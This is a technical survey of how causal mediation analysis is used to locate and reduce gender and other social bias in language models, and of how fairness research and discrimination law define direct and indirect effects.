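A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper neither defined bias nor connected it to the total effect. The connection is weaker than it looks, because a model can be unbiased by the paper's own standard and still have a large total effect. If a model gives "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" but prefers "he" after "man" by 13.1 to 1, as it should, its total effect is 13.1 / 1 − 1, or about 12. The total effect would be zero only if the ratio of "he" to "she" were the same after both words.

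In logits, the total effect of 4.55 is the sum of 1.98, the model's preference for "she" after "nurse", and 2.57, its preference for "he" after "man". So more than half of the effect in the study's example comes from the meaning of "man".

A model that encodes the meaning of "man" better will have a larger total effect even if its stereotypes are no stronger, which complicates comparisons between models. The same problem affects the search for mediators, because a neuron that only encodes that a man is male can have a large indirect effect without representing any stereotype about nurses.

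A neutral replacement word would avoid most of the problem. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) replaced professions with "broadcaster" because its models' predictions were most balanced after that word. If the ratio after "broadcaster" were exactly 1, the total effect for "nurse" would be 1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 6, and a model with balanced predictions after "nurse" would score zero.

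The pronoun prompts do not have this flaw. Either the nurse or the farmer could be a woman, so a model without stereotypes should continue the prompt the same way when "she" becomes "he", giving a total effect of zero. The total effects on these prompts are far smaller than on the profession prompts, but they are better evidence of bias.

A few extreme prompts can also dominate an average of ratios. If nine prompts have a total effect of 10 and one has an effect of 1,000, the average is 109. Vig and colleagues report average total effects for GPT-2 small of 129 for female-stereotyped professions and 15 for male-stereotyped ones, and suggest that people hold narrower views of women's professions.

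These two averages do not fit the overall figure of 112. They would produce it only if about 85% of the prompts were female-stereotyped, but the published list has 29 female professions, 130 male and 10 neutral. The paper may have swapped the labels. If so, the larger effect belongs to male-stereotyped professions, and the suggested explanation fails. The larger effect would then make sense if the model rarely predicts "she" after most professions, because the ratio of "she" to "he" would start very low.

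### Other metrics, masked models and singular "they"

Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other measures. The first was the change in the difference between the two probabilities after they were rescaled to sum to 1. The second was the logarithm of the largest proportional change in either probability, and the third was a standard distance between probability distributions. The same broad patterns appeared, although the effects were less concentrated in a few components.

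The apparent influence of model size varied more with the choice of measure. From the distilled model to GPT-2 XL, the total effect on Winobias grew about ninefold with the original ratio, less than fivefold with the rescaled difference, and by about a quarter with the distance measure. On Winogender, it grew by only about 7% with the distance measure.

Two other models that generate text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few dominant heads and roughly additive effects. The results were weaker for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which are masked models. A masked model fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, and Vig and colleagues tried six methods. For the larger BERT on Winobias, the total effect ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the method, and the effects were concentrated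 in a few heads under one method but not under another.

They also report that larger versions of these models generally have larger total effects. But in their figures for the profession prompts, the effect shrinks as the models get larger, from 16.3 in DistilBERT to 3.7 in BERT-base and 1.8 in BERT-large. RoBERTa's effect falls from 29.6 to 1.8.

The main experiments treat gender as binary, a limitation that Vig and colleagues acknowledge. In a further test, they replaced each profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four smaller trained versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 medium, the effect was spread almost evenly across the layers, and Vig and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The test is confounded because "they" after "The accountant said that"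 could mean a group of other people.

### Newer models

Current models still show gender associations of this kind. *Guilt by Association* (2026) measured them in four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as shifts in the log-odds of female against male words. When a prompt attributed a female-associated concept to a person, the average shift toward female words was between 1.19 and 1.30. Male-associated concepts produced smaller shifts toward male words, between 0.22 and 0.57. Placing a female-associated concept in the scene without attributing it to the person produced a shift at least 68% as large as attributing it did. The paper calls these two kinds of prompt "direct" and "indirect", but neither shift is a mediation effect.

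Yan and colleagues applied the 2020 measure to attention heads in two newer models. On Winobias, patching the 40% of heads with the strongest individual effects, rather than the top 10%, raised the joint effect in Qwen3-1.7B only from 0.089 to 0.092, and a search for the best combination of heads raised it only to 0.097. Results for GPT-2 small were similar. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 40% with the strongest individual effects reached 0.42, but the search found a combination of about the same size that reached 2.75. Heads in that model must interact strongly, so the near-independence that Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2 is not a general property of transformers.

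Researchers have also looked for where newer models carry gender information. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo-7B-Instruct to generate descriptions of patients with particular illnesses. In its output, 94% of multiple sclerosis patients were female, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers then took MLP outputs from the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted them at the name of the illness. The probability of a male patient rose most when they did this at layer 18.

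The patch reliably changed the patient's gender only when Ahsan and colleagues multiplied the inserted values by at least 2. This shows that the layer can control gender, but the change is not a natural indirect effect, because the model does not produce the enlarged values on either prompt. The same approach also worked on the 2020 profession prompts, where inserting values taken from "prostate" in "prostate cancer" and multiplied by 5 changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences.

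Other studies point to different layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated phrasing and found the largest effects in the early layers. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, found the largest effects at the very end of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used questions about six kinds of stereotype in four languages. One question was whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, posed both with and without evidence that it was the grandson.

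| Study | What the patch replaced | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | entries in the profession word's hidden state | embeddings and first layer of GPT-2 |
| Vig and colleagues | attention weights from the pronoun | middle layers of GPT-2 |
| Ahsan and colleagues | MLP output at the name of the illness | layer 18 of OLMo-7B-Instruct |
| *It's How You Ask* | one layer at a time | layers 0 to 7 of 28 |
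| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | hidden states, estimated with gradients | final layer |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies patched different things. A peak at the final layer is also weak evidence about stereotypes specifically, because patching the last token's final hidden state transfers the whole difference between two runs, whatever behaviour a researcher is studying.

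The early peak in *It's How You Ask* is shallow. The average KL divergence was between 6.4 and 6.6 in the early layers and still 5.4 at layer 22. This measure includes any change in the model's predictions, even changes unrelated to gender. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies mediation analysis to models that process images and text, warns that a component with a large effect may also matter for legitimate tasks.

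### Other kinds of bias

The model's representation of race seems to be spread across more layers than its representation of gender. When Ahsan and colleagues tried to change the race of an invented patient, patching had an effect at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, but patching any single layer worked less well than it had for gender. Patching eleven neighbouring layers together worked better.

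*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) suggests how the stages may connect. It prompted small Llama and Qwen models to answer as a person with a given identity. Some attention heads attended strongly to words for racial identity. Replacing early MLP outputs from the "Asian" prompt with those from a "good" prompt reduced that attention, so the early MLPs seem to produce the information the heads respond to. However, the published example uses a single algebra question.

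Chandna and colleagues compared gender bias with nationality bias, such as the tendency to continue "Afghan people are so" with a negative word. They used gradients to rank the connections between components in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. The top connections for the two biases hardly overlapped. Tumurchuluun and colleagues similarly report that none of the individual features they tested had a consistent effect across all the social categories.

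Even the connections for one bias were unstable. Adding "As expected" to the start of the nationality prompts largely changed which connections were identified, although the gender connections were more consistent between two sentence types. Training the models further on Shakespeare also changed the top connections, but the bias itself stayed the same. The connections found to carry a bias may therefore be specific to one version of the model and one way of phrasing the prompt.

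Chandna and colleagues give only modest evidence for their claim that both biases are highly localised. They had to remove about 40% of the connections to cut their measure by 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and about 60% in GPT-2 large. The measure is the total probability of male or positive words among the model's top ten predictions. General damage to the model could also lower this total by shifting probability to unrelated words.

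### Whether a high-scoring head measures bias

A bias score can track something else that varies with bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tests for this problem in DiffHeads, a recent method that does not use matched pairs of prompts. DiffHeads prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, either demanding a direct answer or requesting step-by-step reasoning. It labels an answer unfair if the model picks a group and fair if the model declines, then looks for attention heads that contribute strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones.

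Alam first suspected that the scores reflected answer length, since picking a group takes fewer words than declining. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a ranking of heads based only on length correlated at −0.95 with the ranking based on fairness. To test this, Alam added prompts that asked for very short or very detailed answers, which produced the missing combinations of short fair answers and long unfair ones. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the head score. Across all the answers, the choice of prompt explained 64%.

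So only an intervention revealed that the near-perfect correlation had suggested the wrong explanation. The intervention did not show that the heads respond to bias, though. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the fairness label matched whether the answer named one of the groups, so a head that responds only to group names would score just as well. Swapping one word and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, as Vig and colleagues did, removes differences in instructions and length. But the swap from "nurse" to "man" still changes both a stereotype and the word's literal gender. In Alam's tests, removing the heads that DiffHeads selected did not make the models' answers fairer.

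## Which direct and indirect effects count as unfair

Lawyers and fairness researchers also speak of direct and indirect effects, but their mediators are facts about a person, such as an applicant's qualifications. Vig and colleagues used attention heads and neurons as the mediators in their study of GPT-2. Because the formulas are the same in both settings, it is easy to mistakenly apply a conclusion from one to the other.

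Suppose a company uses a language model to process job applications, and one attention head carries the gender suggested by the applicant's name to the last token. When the model writes a reply, this head helps it choose between "Mr" and "Ms". When the model scores the application, the same head lowers women's scores. Patching could show a large indirect effect in both tasks, but only the second is objectionable because of how the model uses the information, which can't be determined from the size of the effect.

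The word "direct" is also easy to misread. If the mediator is all the hidden states at the applicant's name, the direct effect is zero by definition, as it was for the profession word in GPT-2. But the model would still score the same application differently because of the applicant's gender, which lawyers would call direct discrimination.

### The court's test as a natural direct effect

Pearl takes a hiring example from a 1996 US court ruling, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel. The court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" (or age, sex or religion) "and everything else had been the same".

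Pearl reads the test for hiring discrimination, which changes an applicant's gender and keeps "everything else" the same, as a natural direct effect (NDE). Let x* be a man, x a woman, Z the applicant's qualifications and Y the decision to hire. The test holds qualifications at Z(x*) and compares Y(x, Z(x*)) with Y(x*). The average NDE is how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. For policy, the natural indirect effect (NIE) measures the hiring gap that would remain if employers could not find out an applicant's gender, provided nothing else in the application gives it away.

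For a numerical case, let the qualification be a certificate, and assume that no hidden factors confound the effects:

| | Share with certificate | Hiring rate without it | Hiring rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (x*) | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Women (x) | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The employer hires 44% of men and 26% of women, a total effect of −18 percentage points. The NDE is −10 points and the NIE is −8. They add up to the total effect because the penalty for being a woman is the same with and without the certificate. The employer fails the court's test. If it ignored gender and applied the men's rates to everyone, it would hire 36% of women and pass the test, although a gap of 8 points would remain.

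The law covers more than this test. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) points out that the main US statute on employment discrimination also applies when sex was one "motivating factor" among others. An employer could therefore break the law even if a man would have received the same decision. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) describes two legal frameworks. Disparate treatment prohibits using the protected attribute in the decision. Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, so the remaining 8 points could still be a legal problem if the job does not require the certificate.

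### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a stricter standard. A decision is fair to a person if its probability would be the same had that person belonged to another group, with all the consequences of belonging to it. With Ŷ as the decision, the condition is:

P(Ŷ(x) = y | evidence) = P(Ŷ(x*) = y | evidence)

The evidence is everything known about the actual person, including their gender and qualifications. The calculation has three steps: infer the person's hidden background factors from the evidence, change their gender in the causal model, and compute the new decision. Unlike the court's test, this calculation lets the qualifications change too.

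A woman without the certificate who applies to the employer that ignores gender has a 20% chance of getting the job. We can find her chance as a man by assuming that every woman who has the certificate would also have it as a man. Since 60% of women and 40% of men lack the certificate, a third of the women without it would have it as men. Her chance as a man would then be 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 60%, or about 33%. By this standard, the decision is unfair to her even though the employer never looked at her gender.

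The 33% figure assumes that no woman would lose the certificate by being a man. If some would, more of the others must gain it, and the same table allows any figure up to 60%. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable. They still prefer a standard for individuals, because an average effect of zero is compatible with favouring half of a group and penalising the other half.

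A simple way to satisfy the standard is to use only information that group membership does not affect. Leaving out the protected attribute is not enough. In an example from the paper, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. If a driver's preference for red is the sum of aggressiveness and a group difference, the insurer has to know the driver's race to subtract that difference.

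Meeting the standard can also reduce accuracy. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades using data on 21,790 US law students. A model with every feature, including race and sex, had a root-mean-square error of 0.873. Their first fair model had an error of 0.929 and relied on an estimate of each student's "knowledge", a hidden variable assumed to be independent of race and sex. Their second had an error of 0.918 but required stronger assumptions.

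### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of gender as unfair, but many people would not call an effect unfair if it runs through a qualification the job requires. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) instead define discrimination as an effect along particular causal paths. They imagine a construction firm that considers an applicant's gender, number of children and performance on a strength test. It is fair for gender to influence the hiring decision through the strength test, but not directly or through the number of children. For an accounting job, the path through the strength test would be unfair too.

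*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says that which paths count as unfair depends on ethical standards and on the domain. The causal model cannot be used to determine this. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the path-specific standard reduces to counterfactual fairness if every path counts as unfair.

Nabi and Shpitser applied their method to data on COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. They assumed for illustration that prior convictions were a fair basis for predicting reoffending. In their unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black while holding prior convictions fixed multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race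 from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

The ratio was 2.1 for an approximation of the COMPAS score itself, although the score does not use race as an input. "Direct" here means only "not through prior convictions", so the direct effect can include routes through other inputs, such as family history. Using the ratio to measure discrimination also means treating the path through prior convictions as fair. Kusner and colleagues describe neighbourhoods where arrests are more common because there are more police. If policing also inflates some people's conviction records, that path is partly unfair, and the data contain more discrimination than the ratio measures.

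Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, try to keep more information about each person. Suppose that unfair treatment at school lowers women's test scores by 5 points, and one woman scores 70. Nabi and Shpitser's method would average over the scores that similar people get, so her own score would not count. Chiappa and Gillam would correct her score to 75, which removes the unfair effect and keeps whatever distinguishes her from other women. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the 5-point estimate.

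Zhang and Bareinboim separate out a third part of the observed gap, which comes from factors that influence both group membership and the decision. In their example, a company hires only on education, and education makes people less religious. Believers therefore get fewer jobs, even though the natural direct and indirect effects of religion are both zero. A gap of zero doesn't prove fairness either. In one of their simulations, the observed gap was only 0.009 because direct and indirect effects of about 0.8 each cancelled out.

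In the hiring case, nothing in the model influences an applicant's gender, so the third part is zero. The standards then give these verdicts:

| Standard | Employer penalises women | Employer ignores gender |
|---|---|---|
| Court's test | unfair, 10 points | fair |
| Counterfactual fairness | unfair | unfair |
| Path-specific, certificate is a fair requirement | unfair, 10 points | fair |
| Path-specific, certificate is an unfair requirement | unfair, 18 points | unfair, 8 points |
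| Zhang and Bareinboim's decomposition | 10 points direct, 8 indirect | 8 points indirect |

The fairness papers by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa and Gillam use "indirect effect" to mean the total indirect effect. This usage makes no difference here, because the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

### From a name to a score

Researchers test for hiring discrimination by sending employers identical résumés under names that suggest different races. Nabi and Shpitser see these experiments as testing for a direct effect of race, since the name stands in for race while the qualifications stay the same. To test a language model the same way, one can run it twice on the same résumé, changing only the name.

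Suppose a model gives an application a score of 7 under one name and 6 under another. Part of the gap may come directly from the name, and the rest from what the model infers from it, perhaps that the applicant is less fluent in English. To separate the two, a researcher could have the model write an assessment of the applicant before giving a score, then combine the first name with the assessment written under the second. If the score fell from 7 to 6.2, the NIE through the assessment would be −0.8. The effect of anything the model infers but doesn't write down would still count as direct.

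This indirect effect differs from the one in Pearl's hiring example, where men and women had different qualifications. Here the qualifications are identical, and the name changes only how the model rates them. By the court's test, both routes are part of the direct effect of the name, so a company could not defend its model by showing that most of the bias was "indirect" in this sense.

Pearl's indirect effect describes the policy of removing the name, but a model may still infer gender from other details, such as membership of a women's sports team. When that inference stays inside the model, it is also hard to say what the mediator is. Gaebler and colleagues, who audited language models in 2024, conceded that it is difficult to define what it would mean to change a model's perception of an applicant's race "in isolation from other factors" (quoted in *modeling discrimination*).

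### Sentiment and perceived ideology

Mediators can also be features of the text. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) asks whether an article's attitude toward a topic affects how readers judge its politics, and whether models and people respond alike. The study uses 9,830 news articles labelled left, centre or right by experts at AllSides, a website that rates media bias. Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of GPT-4o-mini, one fine-tuned on 2,000 labelled articles, also labelled the articles. All four comparisons use the same sentiment scores, which Llama-3.3-70B also produced.

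Chatterjee did not edit the articles. The study instead used double machine learning, which predicts both the sentiment and the label from the topics an article covers, then estimates the effect from the variation that remains. With left coded as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, a rise of one standard deviation in sentiment moved the label by:

| Topic | Human experts | Fine-tuned GPT | Original GPT | Llama |
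|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.045 | +0.086 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.028 | +0.046 | +0.050 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.048 | −0.060 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.047 | −0.054 | −0.051 |

Chatterjee concludes that models without fine-tuning inflate the human effects roughly two- to threefold. Among the six topics with significant effects for all four annotators, this is true only of Trump. For the other five, the models' effects were 1.1 to 1.5 times the human ones.

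The mediation analysis covers the 1,424 articles about Trump. The treatment is a rise in sentiment toward Trump from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the mediator is sentiment toward politics in general. The total effect was +0.135 for the human labels, +0.158 for fine-tuned GPT, +0.255 for the original GPT and +0.316 for Llama. The human estimate was not quite significant (95% interval −0.001 to +0.270). Nearly all of the effect was direct for every annotator, with an NDE of +0.124 for the human labels.

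These estimates come from observational data, so they depend on assumptions that patching avoids. The analysis does not control for which outlet published an article, and an outlet may influence both the sentiment and the label. It also assumes that sentiment toward Trump shapes sentiment toward politics and not the reverse, which is hard to establish within a single article. Llama's effects may be large partly because it measured the sentiment as well as assigning labels, but that would not explain why the original GPT also had a large effect for Trump.

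Chatterjee argues that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model weighs evidence as people do. Llama agreed with the experts' labels slightly more often than the original GPT did, but its effects were further from the experts' effects. The evidence for this argument is weak, because it comes from only three models and the most accurate of them, the fine-tuned GPT, was also closest to the human effects overall. A large direct effect does not by itself make a label unfair, because an article's attitude toward a politician may be good evidence of its politics.

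### Whether gender or race can change alone

The fairness standards all involve hypothetically changing someone's gender or race while holding something else fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this misunderstands what gender and race are. A causal diagram assumes modularity, meaning each arrow is a separate mechanism that can change without altering the others.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect of sex through department choice as fair. Separating it from the direct effect requires a diagram with a variable for sex that would keep its meaning even if men and women chose the same departments.

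Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that there is such a variable. They distinguish causing something from being part of what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not an effect of it. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now. Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If the association disappeared, a preference for male applicants would be a different kind of act.

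Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see little moral reason to separate direct from indirect effects, because they argue that the supposedly indirect effects are what make the direct effect wrong. They compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but is not discriminating in the usual sense, because earlobes have no social significance. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination.

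*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that the counterfactual model of racial discrimination is wrong. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) applies this objection to the sentence from the Carson ruling, on the grounds that the sentence reduces race to something like skin type.

The earlobe example gives good reason to think that social meaning matters to what makes discrimination wrong. It is less clear that the direct effect is therefore useless as evidence. A court may need to know whether this employer treated equally qualified men and women differently, even if the answer matters only because of how society treats women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to decide which features are part of a category, so we cannot use their account to decide whether the certificate in the hiring case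 is one of them.

Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race can be shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. They interpret experiments with names as changing how others perceive race, which is one aspect of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that the predominant view in causal inference equates the effect of race with the effect of perceived race. Their earlier argument suggests a difficulty with this view, because if perceiving someone's race includes perceiving what society associates with it, changing the perception changes those associations too.

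Part of this problem does not arise for a language model. Replacing one name with another in an application is a well-defined intervention because every other word stays the same. The network is also modular in the required sense, since patching one head does not change how any other component works. The edit therefore has natural direct and indirect effects, regardless of what race or gender is.

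The effect of swapping one name for another is not necessarily an effect of race, because a name may also suggest a person's age, class or nationality. Averaging over many names reduces the influence of any single one, but it cannot remove associations that most names in a group share. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, some of those associations are part of what race is, so averaging should not be expected to remove them. Replacing "résumé" with "CV" at the top of an application is an equally well-defined edit, and it might change the score by just as much as swapping the name. We have to know what the words mean to people before we can call the name's effect discrimination and the other a quirk.

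## Using mediation analysis to reduce bias

Researchers trying to reduce a model's bias have used mediation analysis in two ways. Some apply a debiasing method and then measure what it changed inside the model. Others find the components with the largest indirect effects and change only those, hoping to remove the bias without harming the model's other abilities. The second approach assumes that the components that carry a bias are also the right ones to change, and the evidence for this is mixed.

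### What debiasing changes inside a model

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, examined two debiasing methods in GPT-2 small. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on text with swapped gender words, so that "her most significant piece of work" becomes "his". The other method trains it further with more dropout, in the hope of weakening associations between words. Jeoung and Diesner also fine-tuned each version to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. They then measured the total effect of replacing a profession with "man" or "woman", using the same ratio of pronoun probabilities as Vig and colleagues:

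| Version of GPT-2 small | Before toxicity training | After toxicity training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.865 | 0.122 |
| Data augmentation | 2.046 | 0.116 |
| Dropout | 1.858 | 0.092 |

The two methods cut the total effect by 29% and 35%, but toxicity training alone cut it by 96%. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may act as an extra round of debiasing, but damage to the model seems more likely. A total effect of 0.122 means that the ratio of "she" to "he" is only about 12% higher after "The woman said that" than after "The engineer said that". Unless the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he" for engineers, the word "woman" now has almost no effect on which pronoun it predicts.

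The averages are also inconsistent. The original model's overall effect (2.865) is lower than its averages for both male-stereotyped professions (3.964) and female-stereotyped ones (30.227). The few neutral professions could not lower the overall average that much, because a proportional change can't be less than −1.

The neurons that changed most were in the word embeddings and the first layer, and Jeoung and Diesner recommend that future debiasing work focus there. But some of this concentration follows from the experiment's design, as it did with the neurons that Vig and colleagues ranked. The most influential attention heads were in layer 0 in the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after data augmentation, and in layer 10 after toxicity training alone. Further training had also changed the connections that Chandna and colleagues ranked highest.

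Other tests of bias gave different results. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model rates a stereotypical sentence as more likely than a matching anti-stereotypical one. Data augmentation lowered this share from 56.9% to 55.0%, but dropout raised it to 57.6%, even though dropout had reduced the total effect more. On one test of how the model's sentence representations associate gender with different topics, both methods raised the bias score from about 0 to over 0.8. Accuracy at detecting toxicity fell only slightly, from 95.0% for the original model to 92.9% with data augmentation and 94.7% with dropout.

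### Choosing which attention heads to retrain

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used mediation analysis to decide what to change in GPT-2 small. They ranked its 144 heads by their natural indirect effects on the profession prompts and took the top ten. They compared this method with a search that removes connections one at a time and with DiffMask+, which learns which ten heads to patch together so that the pronoun changes as much as possible and the other predictions as little as possible. All three methods selected five of the same heads.

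Chintam and colleagues then retrained only the selected heads on about 26,000 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. As controls, they retrained ten random heads that no method had selected, and larger parts of the model. The bias scores below are the share of examples in which the model preferred the stereotypical option, so 0.50 is unbiased. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

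| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Ten heads, mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Ten heads, DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |

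The heads chosen by the connection search scored the same as those chosen by mediation analysis on every test. The best evidence for careful selection comes from CrowS-Pairs, which was not used to choose the heads. On that test, retraining the selected heads reduced bias slightly, while retraining random heads did not. On WinoBias, however, retraining random heads worked at least as well as retraining the selected ones, and retraining the last four attention layers worked better than either.

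Most of the selected heads were in those last four layers, so their advantage over random heads may come partly from their position. Chintam and colleagues could have tested this by drawing random heads from the same layers. Selecting heads also did not protect the model's general ability. Retraining any ten heads raised perplexity by about 17% and lowered accuracy on a grammar test from 0.80 to 0.77 or 0.78. The advantage over retraining the whole model came from changing fewer components, regardless of which ones.

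The choice of prompts also affects which heads are selected. Vig and colleagues found the strongest heads in the middle layers when they used WinoBias, while Chintam and colleagues found them in the late layers with the profession prompts. Heads selected on one test of gender bias may therefore contribute little to the bias measured by another.

### Editing the layers that tracing identifies

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the outcome. Restoring clean values had the largest effects in the early MLPs at the occupation word and in the late attention modules at the last token. They then edited the output matrix W of the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of five models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The new matrix Ŵ minimises:

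‖ŴE − V*‖² + ‖ŴP − WP‖²

E contains the vectors that enter the matrix at occupation words, and V* the outputs that would make "he" and "she" equally likely. P contains vectors from ordinary text. The first term therefore removes the stereotype, and the second keeps the matrix's other outputs close to what they were. The minimum has an exact solution, so the edit needs no retraining of the weights:

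Ŵ = W + (V* − WE)Eᵀ(EEᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹

Cai and colleagues report that the pronoun gap fell by 71.4% on average, although their published results for five models on three tests average about 60%. The models scored almost as well as before on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-J, for example, scored 62.1% on a common-sense test after the edit, compared with 61.8% before it and 49.9% after ordinary fine-tuning of the same number of parameters. The gap fell by about a third for ten neutral professions that the edit had not included.

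As a control, Cai and colleagues made the same edit in other layers. On the profession prompts, the average gap in percentage points was:

| Layers edited | GPT-J | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| Bottom | 7.5 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| Middle | 12.8 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| Top | 23.1 | 18.0 | 13.5 |

Editing the bottom layers worked best, as the tracing predicted. On another test, editing the top layers of GPT-J widened the gap from 12.3 to 21.0 points. However, the edit changes the vectors at the occupation word, and by the top layers attention has already copied much of the information there to the last token. We would therefore expect a late edit to do badly even without the tracing results. Cai and colleagues did not edit the late attention modules, where they had also found large effects.

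Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, found a related pattern in LLaMA 7B but made the opposite choice about where to edit. Their tracing pointed to early MLPs at the profession word and to MLPs in layers 18 to 25 at the last token. They edited layers 21 to 29 because the later group seemed to carry less information about genders that are part of a word's meaning, as in "king". Their edit removes 256 directions, chosen for their association with gendered pronouns, from the output of each MLP in those layers. This also reduced bias, although the edited layers overlap with the top layers where Cai and colleagues' edit had worked poorly in the same model.

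These results can both be right, since one edit targets the occupation word and the other targets the last token. But they show that tracing alone does not determine which layers to edit, because that also depends on the kind of edit.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, also traced bias through several models, but chose which layers to edit by comparing the results of editing different ones. They trained small networks to generate changes to the MLP weights, and found that editing upper layers harmed language ability less than editing lower ones. With their best edit to Llama 3 8B, the share of gender examples in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 72% to 49%. The share in which it preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one also fell, from 96% to 82%.

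### Losing legitimate gender information

A debiased model should be uncertain whether a lifeguard is "he" or "she", but not whether a king is. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured the two kinds of association separately by fitting a line to the model's predictions:

P(he) − P(she) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

For each profession, x_s is how strongly people associate it with men or women, and x_f is how strongly its meaning specifies a gender. Both range from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The coefficient a_s measures the influence of stereotypes, and a_f measures the influence of factual gender.

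A 2023 edit of LLaMA 7B removed almost all of the effect of both stereotypical and factual gender on the model's pronoun predictions. The stereotype coefficient fell from 0.235 to −0.005. The factual coefficient fell from 0.320 to 0.038, so a word that is male by definition moved the pronoun gap by about 4 percentage points, down from 32. The model had become less sensitive to gender in general. The edit had much less effect on other bias tests. On WinoBias, the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical examples fell from 40.3 to 31.5 points.

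The edit modestly reduced the 7B model's general performance. Perplexity rose from 26.1 to 28.9, and scores on question answering changed by at most one point. The 65B model's performance fell more, with accuracy on a set of easy science questions dropping from 73.9% to 67.7%. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared their edit with other debiasing methods but not with the same edit applied to randomly chosen layers.

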